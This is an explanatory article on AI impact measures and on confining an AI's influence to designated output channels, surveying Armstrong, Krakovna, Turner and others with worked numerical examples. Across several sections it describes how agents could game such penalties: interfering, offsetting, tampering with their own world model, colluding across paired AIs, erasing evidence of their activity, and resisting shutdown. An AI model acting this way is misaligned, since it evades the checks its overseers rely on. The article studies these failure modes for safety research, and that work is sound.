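# Impact measures and confining an AI's influence to intended channels

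## What an impact measure is and why it was proposed

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a number for how much an agent changes the world. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a cleaning robot or a program that works through a computer. Designers subtract the impact measure from the agent's reward as a penalty, to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent's task did not call for. A related group of proposals focuses less on the size of an agent's effects than on the channels through which it has them. Both grew out of a problem that researchers usually illustrate with a robot that breaks a vase in its path because its reward doesn't account for the vase.

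*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over if that is the quickest way across. Designers who foresee this can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. Designers can't list every possible harm, and the robot will accept any amount of unlisted damage in exchange for a slightly faster crossing, because that damage doesn't reduce its reward.

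*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) connects the problem of side effects to the frame problem, an older puzzle in AI about how to state everything an action leaves unchanged. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to look for a general remedy rather than leave each designer to handle side effects task by task. First, side effects are similar across very different tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. Second, side effects are bad on average, because the arrangement of a room or a city partly reflects what people want, and a disturbance that ignores those wishes is more likely to make things worse than better.

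### States, policies and Q-values

Most of the work on impact measures describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward). The model has five ingredients:

- a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment (here, where the robot and its box are and whether the vase is whole);
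- a set of actions, such as moving one square, usually including a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier;
- a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value.

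A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The return of a policy is the sum of its discounted rewards. The Q-value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on.

Suppose the straight path across the room takes two moves, the first through the vase, and the way round takes four. Arriving gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. On the straight path, the reward comes one step after the first move, so the Q-value of stepping into the vase is 0.9. On the way round, it comes three steps after, so the Q-value of stepping aside is $0.9^3$, or 0.729. Stepping into the vase has the higher Q-value by 0.171, so the agent breaks it.

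### The general form of the penalty

Krakovna and colleagues write the reward of an agent with an impact penalty in a form that covers most later proposals:

$$r(s_t,a_t)\;-\;\lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state with which the agent's effect is compared. The function $d$ is the deviation measure, the rule that turns the difference between the two states into a number. The penalty factor λ sets how much impact counts against task reward. (Krakovna and colleagues call it β, and other authors use μ.)

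Suppose that breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 1, penalized once, and everything else counts as 0. Going straight is now worth 0.9 − λ, so the robot walks round the vase if λ exceeds 0.171. A flat prohibition on irreversible changes would also protect the vase, but Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because a prohibition would also stop an agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, however much its owner wanted one. Suppose the omelette has the same numbers as the box, so that the first action cracks the eggs, at a deviation of 1, and the second finishes the dish for a reward of 1. Cooking is worth 0.9 − λ and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent cooks if λ is below 0.9. Any λ between 0.171 and 0.9 therefore protects the vase and permits the omelette. The penalty needs no information about vases or eggs to produce this result, because the robot can avoid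 the vase with only a small loss of reward, while the agent has no way to make the omelette without breaking eggs.

A human who already knew that vases matter assigned the deviation of 1 to the broken vase, so the calculation still depends on the endless list. A real impact measure has to produce that number from a general rule, and designing such a rule involves three choices. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) organizes the field's open problems around these choices.

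The baseline might be the room as the robot found it, or the room as it would be now if the robot had stood still. These differ whenever something else in the room is moving. The deviation measure depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan is a constant part of the environment under one description and a source of constant change under another. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli loosely interpret the weight λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

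*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives an earlier version of the formula that scores whole futures instead of single steps: $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the goal term and $R$ is the impact. Unlike the stepwise form, it requires $u$ to have a ceiling that the agent can come close to without much difficulty, while $R$ has none. Otherwise a sufficiently ambitious plan could always score high enough on the goal to outweigh any amount of disruption.

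### What the penalty is supposed to buy

Proponents hope that a badly specified goal will do limited damage if the agent pursuing it changes little in the world. Armstrong and Levinstein consider goals such as "make paperclips", "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak AI pursues them in roughly the way its owners intend. A very powerful one could satisfy them by turning the Earth's resources into paperclips, shutting down the internet, or killing the patient along with the tumour. With a working impact penalty, the same AI would make a few more paperclips, filter a few more messages and kill a few cancer cells, without its designers having to specify everything else they care about.

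Turner and colleagues make a more modest case for impact measures. They treat writing a reward function as a repeated game in which the designers propose a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct what goes wrong. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, the designers can correct the reward and try again, but a correction won't undo the harm if the robot breaks expensive equipment or injures a worker. On this view, the penalty only has to keep mistakes repairable until the next correction. This is much easier to believe than the claim that low impact makes a bad goal safe, though it also assumes that people remain able to make the correction.

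The argument for impact measures assumes that larger changes tend to do more harm, but the size of a change is only loosely related to the harm it does. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described side-effect research in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment", a way to capture some of what people do not want without first working out everything they do want. She also said that a useful impact measure probably has to include some information about human preferences. How much it needs is still disputed.

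Researchers have wanted impact measures both to prevent everyday accidents and to limit very capable agents. Amodei and colleagues argue that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios, which can invite needless speculation. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) also calls for attention to harms well short of catastrophe, such as a robot dirtying a rug by pushing a box across it. As for very capable agents, Krakovna noted in the interview that many imagined catastrophes are, strictly speaking, side effects, since an AI that converts the planet into paperclips destroys everything else in passing. Turner and Multicore, in *Impact Regularization*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, add that theorems suggest gaining power tends to be the best policy for many goals, so a penalty on impact might keep such an agent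 from taking control of the future. *Four Ways An Impact Measure Could Help Alignment* lists some intermediate uses, such as extra protection while developers test a system they do not yet trust.

An impact penalty has to meet a much higher standard for a highly capable agent than for a cleaning robot. A cleaning robot's owner can accept a penalty that works most of the time and adjust it after a failure. A penalty on a highly capable agent has to keep working while the agent searches for the highest-scoring plan, including plans that score well because of a gap in the measure. Evidence that a penalty stops a robot from breaking vases is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a highly capable agent.

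### Limiting the amount or limiting the route

Sometimes people want an AI to have a large impact. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the earliest proposals in this field, gives the example in *Reduced impact AI* of a comet on course for Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the Moon that could vaporise the comet, but they lack the data to aim it, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. Whether the planet stays habitable depends on the answer, so an AI penalised for every difference it makes would have a strong reason to withhold the correct coordinates.

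Armstrong's remedy is to exempt an output channel from the penalty. A channel is a route by which an agent's actions affect some part of the world. In this design, the AI may influence the future by any amount through the coordinates it reports, and the penalty applies to any difference it makes beyond the content of that answer. Suppose the AI also sends a laser technician a private note that persuades her to take Friday off. The note's effect is trivial next to the rescue of the Earth, so a limit on the amount of influence would tolerate the note far more readily than the coordinates. A limit on the route would allow the coordinates but not the note, because only the coordinates travel through the channel the designers provided.

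Armstrong remarked that he had mainly built an AI with "no back channels for action", as opposed to one with a reduced impact. The two ideas still overlap in his design, because the penalty for effects outside the channel depends on their size. A few extra paperclips in a room through which thousands pass every day would be lost in the normal variation and incur almost no penalty. Because the permitted message is exempt, the penalty does nothing to make it safe. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the method blocks other routes and confines the risk to the output, which "can still be very dangerous". People can at least check an output of three numbers for a laser, but a long document of advice is harder to check.

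Amodei and colleagues described a similar idea, which they called "variable indifference", while discussing agents that tamper with their own reward. A powerful optimiser would pursue reward without trying to influence chosen parts of its environment, such as human behaviour. They offered no method for achieving this, and warned that the variables a designer chooses may be poor proxies for what the designer cares about.

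### Where the proposals came from

Armstrong's first post on reduced impact, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2012. He proposed a penalty that compares the world with the AI to the world without it, and asked readers for mathematical tools to make the comparison precise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, replied that a huge penalty defined over the whole world seemed likely to produce an AI that exerts a great deal of power to keep the penalty down. Armstrong followed with *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* in 2013 and had published the output channel idea by January 2014. His paper with Benjamin Levinstein, dated 2015 but not widely available until 2017, collected these ideas.

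*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the question to mainstream machine learning in 2016. Besides a penalty on change, it discussed a fixed "budget" of impact, a penalty that an agent could learn across many tasks, and a penalty on empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's possible actions give it over future states. The paper also noted that empowerment would not work unmodified. For example, a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit to the measure, because the agent can only press it or not press it.

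Little had been written on impact measures until then. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, recalls that his survey of the first five years after Armstrong's post covered only four papers, including the post. Research sped up once there were environments to run experiments in. In late 2017 *AI Safety Gridworlds* introduced a grid in which the shortest path to the goal pushes a box irretrievably into a corner and a slightly longer path does not. Krakovna and colleagues followed in 2018 with a penalty for making states of the world less reachable. In 2019 Turner and colleagues used goals instead of states, penalising changes in the agent's ability to achieve them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) moved the experiments to more complex worlds, parts of which change on their own, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) revisited the baseline by considering what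 an agent might have to do next.

Work on confining an AI's influence to intended channels resumed with *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which tries to remove an agent's reason to use a sensitive part of the world as a means to its goal. Work on the penalty approach has also continued. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the 2019 measure of Turner and colleagues and adjusts the penalty weight λ while the system is running.

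## Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact by comparing a world in which the AI runs with one in which it never started. In their formula, $U = u - \mu R$, the penalty $R$ is the size of the difference between the two worlds. They spend most of the paper trying to define $R$ so that a small value means the AI changed nothing important, and the rest on how an AI under such a penalty could still do anything useful. They ran no experiments and support their definitions only with arguments and examples.

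### The event X

The comparison only makes sense if there is some chance that the AI stays off. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine that the starting signal travels along a wire through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, which might block it. $X$ is the event that the signal arrives and the AI starts, and $\neg X$ ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The designers want to use their AI, so they make $X$ almost certain. The comparison still works, because a probability conditional on $\neg X$ describes what the world would be like if the signal failed, however unlikely that is. Later work in reinforcement learning used a simpler baseline, in which the agent exists but takes the no-op.

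If the signal did fail, the designers would probably notice and try again, so the world that was supposed to lack the AI would soon contain it. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this problem and refer to other work for ways to make the AI disregard later attempts. A second difficulty is that people who see an AI running will talk about it and change their plans, whatever it does. The designers can reduce this effect by sealing the AI in a box that hides whether it is on. Boxes in AI safety are usually meant to confine the AI, but here the penalty is meant to do that, and the box only keeps the AI's existence from affecting the world.

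### Coarse graining

Let $w$ be a complete description of a world, down to the last atom. Any such world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so no world has positive probability under both $X$ and $\neg X$. The differences $|P(w|X) - P(w|\neg X)|$ over all worlds therefore always sum to 2, whether the AI makes one paperclip or dismantles the planet. Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky's entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that a penalty at its maximum for every action doesn't affect which action the AI chooses.

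Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is coarse graining, which means sorting worlds into cells and ignoring differences within a cell. They call their version "twenty billion questions". The designers pick a vast list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each world $w$ then has a list of values, $V_w$, and two worlds with the same list belong to the same cell. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

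$$R = \max_w |P(V_w|X) - P(V_w|\neg X)|$$

Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI computes $R$ from its own predictions. The definitions can also be rough. The Shanghai figure could be the signal from a particular wire, as long as it means the same thing in both worlds. But the designers must leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. The whole county's electricity use is acceptable if the AI's share is small compared with the usual variation.

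A toy version has three variables: air pressure in Dhaka (high or low), the Shanghai index (closes up or down), and the county's electricity use (high or low). Their values combine into eight cells. With the AI off, each variable is an independent coin flip, so each cell has a probability of 0.125.

The AI's goal is to make paperclips, and $u$ reaches its maximum of 1 at a thousand clips. Under the modest plan, the AI makes 900 clips in a small workshop, which raises the chance of high electricity use from 50% to 50.4%. Under the ambitious plan, it takes over the power grid and buys up metal to make sure it reaches a thousand. This raises the chance of high electricity use to 99% and the chance that the index closes up to 90%. Neither plan affects the air pressure in Dhaka, so each row below covers two equally likely cells, one for each pressure level.

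| Shanghai index | Electricity use | AI off | Modest plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | high | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.4455 |
| up | low | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.0045 |
| down | high | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.0495 |
| down | low | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.0005 |

The largest change is 0.001 under the modest plan and 0.3205 under the ambitious one. If μ is 10, the modest plan scores 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89, the ambitious plan scores 1 − 3.205 = −2.205, and doing nothing scores 0. The AI therefore chooses the modest plan and makes 900 paperclips.

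The AI could beat both plans by taking over the world while keeping these three variables at their usual odds, with a penalty of zero. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to whatever values it liked. They hope to catch it earlier by tracking a few billion varied quantities, because an AI that is still gathering power would disturb some of them. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they expect the difficulty of finding a loophole to grow quickly too.

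However, adding variables also weakens this particular formula. If the variables are independent coin flips, each new one halves the probability of every cell. An AI that forces a single variable to come out high changes each cell by 0.125 when there are three variables, but by less than a billionth when there are thirty. The maximum over cells is therefore large if an AI fixes a great many variables, but tiny if it transforms only a few. Adding up the changes over all cells avoids this problem, since the total is 1 with either three or thirty variables. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, avoids this problem too, by comparing the variables one by one and taking the expected value of the largest difference.

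Naiff and Goel's version has a problem that Armstrong pointed out in his 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. The AI should estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. If it estimates the difference between the worlds directly, it will expect its existence to move a hurricane somewhere, and it will record a large impact even though it can't predict where the hurricane will go. Naiff and Goel's formula averages the difference itself, so it has this problem whenever a variable depends on the weather.

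Subtracting afterwards means the AI is penalized only for effects it can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein want this. They think, for example, that serving an undecided voter apricots instead of biscuits shouldn't count as high impact, even if it happens to swing a close election. But the same rule excuses harm the AI doesn't foresee in detail. Arbital asks whether it would be acceptable for the AI to release poison into the environment as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt.

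### Other ways to define a small difference

Armstrong and Levinstein also try to measure how important it is to know that the AI is on. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a large set of utility functions, covering as much as possible of what people might care about, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be a large set of other facts about the world. The penalty is then

$$R = \max_{v,\,S}\; \big|\,\mathbb{E}[v \mid X, S] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \neg X, S]\,\big|$$

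Here $v$ can be any function in $\mathcal{U}$ and $S$ any set of facts from $\mathcal{F}$. $R$ is the most that learning whether the AI is on could change the forecast of how well any of the utility functions will do, for someone who already knows the facts in $S$. Learning that a paperclip-maximizing superintelligence is on would change almost every such forecast, while learning that a low-impact AI is on would matter no more than any other fact. This approach requires choosing utility functions instead of variables, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI might choose them.

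Armstrong's 2012 post includes a variation on this idea based on which other facts matter. In a world without a powerful AI, the name of the next US president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI is about to take over, the possibility of such a hack matters more. An AI that had to leave the relative importance of all such facts unchanged would find it very hard to take over, though Armstrong had no clear way to measure importance.

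A third definition equates low impact with being hard to detect. If historians with access to every surviving record can't tell whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little effect on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same test to the AI by imagining an ideal reasoner who examines the world at a later time, perhaps after fifty years, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever turned on. Because this reasoner might always succeed with all the evidence, they give it a random sample and ask what fraction ρ of the evidence it needs before the sample is ten times as probable under one answer as under the other.

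For example, suppose there are a million independent records. If a powerful AI has made each one twice as probable as it would otherwise have been, the reasoner needs only four records, because $2^4$ is 16. If a quiet AI has made each one only 1% more probable, the reasoner needs 232. The paper sets $R$ equal to the smallest sufficient ρ, but this can't be right as a penalty, because it would be larger for the quiet AI than for the powerful one. The penalty has to fall as ρ rises, as $1 - \rho$ or $1/\rho$ would.

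Even with that correction, the measure is hard for the AI to apply, because it has to predict what a far better reasoner would conclude from evidence that doesn't exist yet. The measure also depends on the date of the inspection. A reader of *Reduced impact AI: no back channels*, Armstrong's post about the comet and the laser, objected that a sufficiently advanced AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year resetting the evidence.

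The most abstract proposal compares only the shapes of the two probability distributions and ignores the content of the worlds. Without a powerful AI, probability is spread over many different futures, whereas an AI that optimises the world for its goal would concentrate it on a few. The standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, doesn't work here because it becomes infinite when something possible under one distribution has zero probability under the other, which is always true of $X$ itself. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that bounded measures might work. But comparing shapes can miss a catastrophe. If the AI turns a 90% chance of peace and a 10% chance of war into the reverse, the shape of the distribution stays the same.

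### Exempting a designated output

All these penalties also count the effects that the AI's operator wants. Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider this the main problem with the proposal. An AI that builds a house for its operator also changes the operator's life and career and the local economy, so it could lower its penalty by building the house and then keeping the operator out.

Yudkowsky objected that a huge penalty would drive an AI to exert power, and another commenter under *The mathematics of reduced impact* pointed out that the AI can always do nothing. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, the AI will reject any plan with a penalty above 1, including a vast campaign to steer the world back on course. A third commenter, Wedrifid, answered with a case in which doing nothing has a large penalty. Researchers ask an AI whether a program ever halts. A "yes" would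 prove a theorem that leads to a new energy source, and a refusal to answer would show the researchers how much the question matters. The AI predicts a large effect whether it answers or not, so it has a reason to do something drastic to cancel that effect.

Armstrong and Levinstein turn the exempt output channel into a formula by putting the AI's output, $O$, on both sides of the comparison:

$$R = \max_w |P(V_w|X,O) - P(V_w|\neg X,O)|$$

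A backup device sends a random message whenever the AI is off, so any message has some chance of appearing without the AI. In Wedrifid's case, the AI compares a world in which it answered "yes" with one in which the backup device happened to send "yes". The researchers discover the new source of energy in both worlds, so the discovery adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI also broke into a laboratory's computers, the break-in would occur only in the world where the AI is on and would count in full toward the penalty.

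The exemption covers harmful consequences of the output as well as useful ones. Arbital gives the example of an AI that is assigned to paint every car pink and does so with self-replicating nanomachines. If everything that follows from the finished task is exempt, the spread of the nanomachines is exempt along with the owners' surprise at their pink cars. Separating these two effects seems to require a judgment about which consequences people would accept, and the point of an impact measure was to avoid such judgments.

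Long messages cause a further problem. A random device has a one in a thousand chance of producing a given three-digit number, but less than a one in 10²⁸⁰⁰ chance of producing a given page of 2,000 letters. If such a page did appear while the AI was off, the most likely explanation would be that somebody had tampered with the device, so the AI would be comparing its own world with one where that tampering had happened.

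Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a version that exempts a result. Suppose the owners want stock tips. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector does this when the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good, and the comparison takes this announcement, $A$, as given in both worlds. A random selector would earn the announcement once in a thousand times, so the baseline world is lucky but not bizarre. The AI can only give advice that the selector might have given anyway, but it makes the best advice much more probable. For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein want $P(A|\neg X)$, the probability of the announcement with the AI off, to stay reasonably high. They also warn against making $A$ the AI's goal, because the AI could then bring about the announcement in many ways that don't involve good advice.

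### Two AIs and an asteroid

Another way to get a large effect is to divide a task among AIs that each achieve almost nothing alone. Armstrong and Levinstein's example is like the case of the comet and the laser, but the target is an asteroid and two AIs share the aiming. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. $X$ is now the event that Alice is on, and $Y$ the event that Bob is on. Alice's utility function counts only worlds in which Bob is off, and Bob's counts only worlds in which Alice is off.

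Suppose each coordinate has a thousand possible values, the laser needs both to be right, and a random number replaces the answer of any AI that is off. Alice calculates her penalty assuming that Bob is off. If she is off too, the laser hits with a probability of one in a million. If she gives the correct x-coordinate, the probability rises to one in a thousand, a difference of 0.000999. With $u = 1$ for a correct answer and μ = 100, her penalty is 0.0999 and her score is about 0.9, so she answers. Bob does the same calculation and answers too. Since both are in fact on, the laser hits the asteroid. If Alice had counted worlds in which Bob is on, her answer would have raised the chance of a hit from 0.001 to 1, her penalty would have been 99.9, and she would not have given the coordinate.

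This works without deceiving Alice. She can be almost certain that Bob is on and still give the correct answer, because her score doesn't depend on what happens in worlds where Bob is on. The arrangement fails if the AIs are robots that move around and meet. Each would then have to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and Armstrong and Levinstein say the robots' behaviour would probably become undefined.

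Armstrong and Levinstein claim that the arrangement still prevents the AIs from sneaking anything dangerous into the coordinates. This is doubtful, because Alice is not penalized for anything that happens only when Bob is on, and Bob is almost always on. In *High impact from low impact*, an earlier forum post on the same idea, Armstrong noted that one AI could build an agent that behaves well if the other AI is off and "completely crazily" if the other AI is on. The paper raises the same difficulty for AIs that are allowed to act more freely. A plan that does nothing if the other AI is off, but starts a nuclear war if the other AI is on, counts as low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein would like to exclude such plans as unnatural but know of no easy way to do so. They compare the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented word for things that are green if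 observed before a certain date and blue otherwise.

An AI that can only output a three-digit number has little room for such a plan. Even so, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in a comment on Armstrong's 2017 post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* that the coordinates could be risky. If people give the AI a complete mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, finding the coordinates is a safe math problem. But if the AI has to work out the physics for itself, its "correct" coordinate might exploit an unintended way of influencing the world.

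The effect that makes the laser work can also occur by accident. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each calculates that the task would get done without it, so each counts its own impact as almost nothing, however large the task. Armstrong and Levinstein address such problems by making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. An AI that assumes it has no partner will count the whole task as its own impact. But the same assumption lets Alice and Bob deflect an asteroid at almost no penalty, so it isn't a general safeguard against AIs whose effects add up.

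### Relying on the AI's own estimates

In every version, the AI calculates $R$ with its own model of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what would happen if the AI changed that model. An AI that wants to have a low impact should also want its future self to have one, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring. The risk depends largely on how the designers specify the model. If $R$ refers to "the output of that box over there", the AI can lower its penalty by altering the box. An AI could also leave the model alone and change how it processes information before the model receives it.

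Naiff and Goel list this kind of tampering among the field's neglected problems and consider it as important as the choice of a baseline or a measure. They think an AI has a stronger incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, because an AI that misjudges its own impact becomes free to pursue its goals in the real world. An AI that corrupted its whole model would also plan badly, so the greater danger is probably a narrow change that affects the penalty and little else.

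Armstrong and Levinstein add that $R$ is not a utility function, and that a goal which isn't an ordinary utility function tends to be unstable because an agent with such a goal will try to change it if it can. They had no proof that their list of problems was complete. They note that people who fix a design one flaw at a time stop when they can't think of any more flaws, which may happen before the design is safe.

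## Choosing a baseline and counting the states that can still be reached

A world in which the AI never started is hard to compute, so researchers in reinforcement learning compare the agent's current state with a baseline state of the same environment. Krakovna and colleagues studied three baselines: the state in which the agent started, the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing since then, and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. They built two small gridworlds around a conveyor belt to show how the choice of baseline changes the agent's behaviour.

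In the Sushi world, the belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, towards a hungry person who eats it at the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square. It should leave the dish alone, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent knocks the dish off the belt. In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off, and should then leave it where it is.

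A crude deviation measure is enough to compare the baselines. Suppose the deviation is 1 on every step when the condition of the dish (whole or eaten) or vase (intact or broken) differs from the baseline, and 0 otherwise. The penalty weight λ is 1, and there is no discounting. In the Sushi world, the dish reaches the person on the agent's last step, so its condition matters for only one step. The Vase world runs for 20 steps. The agent takes the vase off the belt at step 2, and it would otherwise have broken at step 5. If the agent puts the vase back, it breaks at step 8.

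### The starting state

Earlier work on safe exploration used the starting state as a baseline, by rewarding agents for staying able to return to it. This works well if only the agent changes the world. In the Sushi world, however, the person is about to eat the dish. An agent that walks straight to the goal scores 50 − 1 = 49, because the eaten dish differs from the dish at the start. An agent that knocks the dish off the belt scores 50. This is called interference, because the agent stops a change that would have happened without it, only to lower its penalty.

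In her AXRP interview, Krakovna also raised a more serious worry than the lost plate of sushi. An agent with this incentive might try to control its environment to keep things stable, and prevent people from making choices that use up options.

The starting state works well as a baseline in the Vase world because the vase starts intact and the designers want it to stay that way. The agent scores 50 if it rescues the vase and leaves it alone. If it puts the vase back, the vase is broken from step 8 to step 20, and the agent scores 50 − 13 = 37.

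### Inaction since the start

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in at the same moment if the agent had taken the no-op at every step. It removes the incentive to interfere, since the person eats the sushi in the baseline too. The agent now scores 50 if it leaves the dish alone and 49 if it takes it.

In the Vase world's baseline, the vase breaks at step 5. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone differs from the baseline from step 5 to step 20 and scores 50 − 16 = 34. An agent that collects its reward and then puts the vase back differs only on steps 5, 6 and 7, and scores 47. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The agent undoes the result its designers wanted because that result also differs from what would have happened without the agent.

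### Stepwise inaction and delayed effects

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, keeps the agent's earlier actions and replaces only its last one with a no-op. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays intact in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

But this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is in the air, still intact, as it would be if the agent had held on to it. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing on the last step wouldn't have saved it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent never incurs a penalty for it.

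Inaction rollouts solve this problem by comparing two predicted futures. A model of the environment predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing after its current action, and what would happen if it did nothing starting from the baseline state. The penalty depends on the difference between the two predictions. The vase shatters in the first and survives in the second, so the agent incurs the penalty when it lets go of the vase.

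Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over each whole rollout, giving the state $k$ steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. If γ is 0.9 and the vase breaks after two steps, the difference has a total weight of $0.9^2$, or 0.81. If it breaks after 50 steps, the total weight is about 0.005. The average includes every delayed effect, but very late ones add almost nothing to the penalty.

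The table gives the agent's score in both worlds under each baseline. For simplicity, a difference between rollouts counts as 1 no matter how late it appears.

| Baseline | Sushi: leaves the dish | Sushi: takes the dish | Vase: rescues it | Vase: rescues it, then puts it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 49 | 50 | 50 | 37 |
| Inaction since the start | 50 | 49 | 34 | 47 |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
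| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 50 | 49 | 49 | 48 |

Stepwise inaction alone gives the agent no reason either to misbehave or to avoid misbehaving. If rollouts are added, the agent does best in both worlds by doing what its designers want.

### When an agent should undo its own effects

Based on these results, Krakovna initially considered stepwise inaction the best baseline, but she later gave up this view because of a case in which the agent ought to offset an effect of its own action. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The designers want the agent to close the door behind it.

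With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove this penalty. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. If the deviation measure counts every difference, closing the door adds a second penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. If the measure counts only losses, closing the door adds no penalty, but it takes an extra step and gains the agent nothing. The older inaction baseline handles this case correctly because the door never opens in that baseline, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

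In the 2020 LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika) gave a more alarming version. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and will then keep its speed unless the agent brakes. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead. As soon as the agent accelerates, it incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian. From then on, the default is to drive through the light, so braking counts as a departure from the default.

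Armstrong commented under the post that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. Before the agent accelerates, the pedestrian's death counts as a change to the world, but a moment later the pedestrian's survival does. (Armstrong also objected that an agent can get round the penalty by building a second agent.)

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but an open door is only a means of getting to the store, while an intact vase is the point of the task. No baseline can distinguish these cases without information about what the task is for, and researchers have proposed several sources for that information.

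Krakovna proposes returning to the baseline of inaction since the start and using the task reward to specify that the vase should stay intact. Instead of a single reward for taking the vase off the belt, the agent would earn a reward on every step when the vase is intact. In the example above, the agent receives a penalty of λ for an intact vase on each step after the vase would have broken, so it keeps the vase intact if the reward per step exceeds λ. Krakovna also said in the AXRP interview that the Vase world's original reward was badly designed. In her first version, the agent repeatedly moved the vase off and back onto the belt to collect more reward, until she changed the layout so that it couldn't catch the vase twice.

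*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* raises three objections to this proposal. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept other side effects of reaching the rewarded states. Many tasks have no single state that marks their completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, also objected that the value of a cure for cancer lies in what people do with the years they gain, and nobody can write all of that into a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and said she had no good answer.

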